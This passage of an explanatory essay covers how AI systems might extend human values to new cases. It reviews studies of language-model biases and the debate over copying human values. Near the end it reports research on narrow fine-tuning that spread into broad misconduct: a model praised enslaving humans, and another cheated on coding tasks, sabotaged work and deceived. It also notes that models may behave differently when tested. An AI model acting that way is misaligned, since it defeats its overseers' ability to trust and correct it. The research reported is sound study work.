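On this view, the danger depends on how long a system learns without supervision. Byrnes thinks disagreement about the sharp left turn comes partly from different assumptions about how long that will be. Developers who check a system often can correct a bad extension of its values before it leads to others. But if the system learns by itself, it keeps discovering new options and so creates its own distribution shift, as people did when they invented contraception and video games.

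Byrnes explains that learning without supervision can work when the learner can tell which ideas make sense. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, for example, would come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new information. An AI system can also improve at mathematics by searching for formal proofs and keeping the ones that pass, because computers can check such proofs perfectly. No program can check a moral conclusion in this way, so a system that developed its own moral ideas would have to judge them itself, and a flaw in its judgment would affect everything it built on them.

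Ev would also recognize a great deal. People still avoid injury, even though cars are a new way of getting hurt. A value that training rewards strongly in many different situations may therefore survive a large shift. But a car crash hurts in much the same way as a fall, so the old cue still works. Harm to someone on another continent may provide none of the cues that used to produce sympathy. The human record therefore gives better reason to expect AI systems to keep a trained aversion where the familiar cues are present than where they are missing.

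Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

### New cases without a single right answer

The argument so far has assumed that there is a correct way to extend a value and that a system may miss it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that a correct way always exists. He gives the example of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People may disagree about this because they have different values or because they extend the same values differently. Someone may still care a great deal that an AI system extends her values in her way, even if she can't say exactly what that is.

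Carlsmith thinks philosophy helps people extend ideas to unfamiliar cases. People doing philosophy compare their intuitions with general principles and revise either until the two fit. But consistency alone doesn't determine the answer, as Ruth's case of the dog and the sow showed. An AI system could therefore reason with perfect logic and still reach conclusions that its users would reject on reflection.

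He separates the ability to reason as people do from the disposition to do it. Advanced systems will probably be able to predict how people would extend their own concepts, so he worries more about whether they will act on those predictions. Science offers less guidance here than elsewhere because observation can eventually show whether a forecast was right, but not whether an ethical argument was correct.

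Carlsmith thinks an AI system can be safe without getting all of philosophy right. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters. It also takes no subtle reasoning to see that killing everyone or lying about one's aims is unacceptable. Manipulation is harder to judge, because a very capable system may be able to influence people in ways they don't understand. It would then have to apply the concept of manipulation correctly in cases where nobody could check its answer.

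### Predicting values from other values

Some new cases are much easier than the one about pigs. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting what people value from the few choices they have been able to make. He has never had to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can guess that he wouldn't want one there. We can guess this because people value many things as means to other things they value, and a scorpion would threaten his health.

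He proposes that an AI system could make the same inference by calculating

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. A vaccine cuts her risk from 15 to 5 percent. That reduction is worth (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.15) = 10 to her, and if she rates the injection at −1, being vaccinated is worth 9. A system could calculate this from her ratings and the risks without having observed her choose a vaccine.

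This method should work well for unprecedented disasters, because they would destroy things that people obviously value. It is less useful for the pig experiments, where people disagree about what matters for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do for a smoker who falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless.

Before an AI system can extend human values, its developers have to decide which choices count as evidence of them. In the polar bear study, for example, a system that learned from people who saw only one appeal would infer that they placed no value on the second hundred bears, while one that learned from people who saw both would infer that they valued those bears nearly as much as the first hundred.

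### Language models and the identified victim

Researchers have begun to test language models with experiments designed for people. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 models from nine companies versions of the Rokia appeal. Each model had an imaginary $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. The study's ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers, collected in March and April 2026. Because the same 16 models answered repeatedly, these answers are much weaker evidence about language models in general than answers from 51,955 independent participants would be about people.

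The first experiment, with 3,726 answers, is the best test of the basic effect. On average, models gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to victims described by statistics (d = 0.223). But the models differed greatly, as this selection shows.

| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
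| LLaMA 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the identified victim. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 gave significantly less. Two others gave the full $5 every time, so the test couldn't have detected a preference in them.

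The average model's bias was close to the published human result, although Raiyan concludes that the effect in models is about twice as large as in people. He gives the human effect as d = 0.10, but that figure comes from the 2016 analysis of 41 comparisons, which reported it as a correlation, r = .10, for single victims. This correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. The human result is itself disputed, since the corrected estimate and the large replications are close to zero.

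He also argues that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, strengthens the effect. In LLaMA 3 70B, d rises from 0.47 in the base version to 1.38 in the tuned one, which seems to support this, but the gap in dollars grows only from $0.86 to $0.99. Since d is the gap divided by the variation in the answers, it rises mainly because the tuned model's answers vary much less. Low variation also makes Claude's gap of five cents look substantial. Kimi's gap of $1.18 and GPT-5.2's gap of 68 cents in the other direction are large by either measure.

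Models trained to reason before answering do not seem to always reverse the identifiable victim effect. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 reversed it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, also reasoning models, strongly favored the identified victim.

### What prompts and published experiments add

In one experiment, Raiyan prompted models to reason in different ways before choosing. Without these prompts, the models gave 17 cents more to the identified victim than to statistical victims. The gap grew to 42 cents when they were asked to think step by step about the situation and the effective use of the money, and to 29 cents when they reasoned about the victims' feelings. When they reasoned about lives saved per dollar, the gap disappeared, and they gave statistical victims 8 cents more.

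In the earlier experiments with people, by contrast, deliberation reduced the preference for an identified child. Raiyan suggests that each sentence a model writes about a sympathetic victim makes the next one more emotional, but he didn't analyze the written reasoning to check this.

The original study was also almost certainly in the models' training data. The prompts mentioned Rokia, Save the Children and a $5 payment for a survey, and when Raiyan asked models about the identifiable victim effect, they almost always defined it correctly. In nine of the ten experiments, the model was also told that it was a participant in a behavioral economics study and should answer as a person would. A model that favored Rokia under those instructions may have been imitating a participant rather than showing a preference that would affect a real decision about aid.

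Imitation can't explain all the model results, because some differ from the published human results. Teaching people about the identifiable victim effect made them give less to Rokia, but the same lesson made models give 18 cents less to statistical victims and left their gifts to Rokia unchanged. Kogut and Ritov found that identification increased gifts to a single child more than gifts to a group. In models it increased gifts to the group slightly more, and with full descriptions models gave almost the same amount to one child as to eight, $3.59 or $3.60.

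In another experiment, models' average gifts fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. This drop in giving as the number of victims rises is called compassion fade, and large human studies mostly fail to find it. Models may therefore be reproducing a bias that is more common in writing about human nature than in human behavior. Researchers could test this with new scenarios unlike any famous experiment, and with real tasks such as ranking grant applications.

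Raiyan warns that later models may behave differently. The 16 models he tested already differ from one another, which is a good reason not to assume that any other model matches their average.

### Omission bias

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models with people on moral dilemmas in a 2025 paper. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might advise a user against doing something if she asked whether to do it, and against refraining if she asked whether to refrain.

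People didn't show this second bias, and no account of human evolution would predict it. A comparison of models with and without the final training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source of both biases. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas where a person's own interest conflicted with the group's, so they weren't less moral than people in every way.

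### Learning a value or a style

The studies described so far examine which option a model favors, while *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models infer about someone else's values. Its method resembles showing a program cows only in pastures and then showing it a cow on a beach.

Researchers showed models examples in which a user repeatedly chose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes casually. Her choices could reflect a preference for avoiding harm or for formal writing. The researchers then asked whether she would prefer a formal assistant that is fair or a casual one that avoids harm, and counted how often models based their answer on the value rather than the style.

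Nine models did so in only 30 percent of 104,725 answers, and every model scored below 50 percent. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to 25 percent, and the researchers noticed that the models' written explanations often mentioned the style.

The examples fit both answers equally well, so choosing the style isn't exactly a mistake. Some people care more about an assistant's manner than its ethics. But when models were explicitly told to go by the value, the score rose only to 33 percent. They did much better when the prompt stated which value each option represented, so they seem to have had trouble working this out from the examples.

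Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could match the descriptions to the values but didn't give them the main test, so we don't know whether a human assistant would have done better. The researchers also put the examples in the prompt rather than training models on them, and the models date from April 2025 or earlier. The result is a warning that a set of choices may reveal little to a system, but it doesn't show that current systems hold shallow values of their own.

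### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions.

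The researchers then kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't produce the wider misconduct. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the request implied about whoever supplied the code. Giving flawed code to someone who doesn't know about the flaws suggests malice, and the model seems to have extended that malice to other subjects.

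Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and to deceive. When the training instructions said this kind of cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly didn't follow.

Pessimists can point out that nobody trained these models to be hostile, and that a small amount of narrow training changed them a great deal. Optimists can reply that the changes followed a human pattern, since we also expect someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software to be untrustworthy in other ways. If bad conduct spreads because models have learned which traits tend to occur together in people, good conduct may spread too, though the experiments don't show that it spreads as far or lasts as long.

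### Human text, retraining, and no kin or rivals

AI systems differ from people in ways that affect what either side can conclude. Language models learn from text written by people, so they start with human concepts that natural selection would have had to build from nothing. They also learn people's biases and theories about those biases. So when a model behaves like a person in an experiment, the cause may be quite different.

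Developers can also test a system, look for patterns inside the network, and train it again. Natural selection had no aim and could only favor some existing variants over others. After Betley's experiments, researchers at OpenAI found internal activity linked to the misconduct, and largely reversed the misconduct by training the model on a few hundred good examples. Being able to correct a system this way is an advantage over Ev, but it helps only with problems that developers notice. They may miss some, because a model that recognizes a well-known experiment may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use.

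Language models didn't evolve among relatives, trading partners or enemies. They therefore didn't inherit the favoritism toward kin that Hamilton's rule explains, or hostility to outsiders from a history of raids. Yet Raiyan found that models gave an average of $4.08 to identified victims in places such as the United States and $3.80 to those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave $4.53 and $2.76. Any such favoritism must come from the text the models were trained on or from later training, and developers may be able to remove it without having to overcome an evolved attachment.

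Models face a weak kind of selection, because companies keep the ones customers like. This could favor flattery, but there is no obvious reason for it to favor loyalty to a tribe.

### Whether to copy human values at all

If a model extends human values exactly as people do, it will also copy any flaws in those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that some human values are unjustified because of how they evolved. They compare learning how a value evolved to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it.

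Some debunking arguments apply only to particular values, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for one's own species. If people favor their own group because this helped their ancestors leave more descendants, that history is no reason to think outsiders matter less. A developer who accepted this could try to leave the preference out of an AI system. But sympathy also evolved because it was useful, so an evolutionary origin can't be enough to discredit a value. Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think the argument doesn't apply to impartial concern for everyone, because selection is unlikely to have favored it.

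A more ambitious version is that evolution has distorted all our values beyond repair. In that case, nobody could say what an AI system should value, since any proposal would rely on the same distorted judgment. Dale and Saad note that all these arguments are very controversial, but they think developers have to consider them anyway, partly because an AI system might find one convincing and abandon the values it was given.

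Some favor a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views influence a system's decisions and none has complete control. This would limit the damage if one view turned out to be an evolutionary accident. Someone would still have to decide which views to include.
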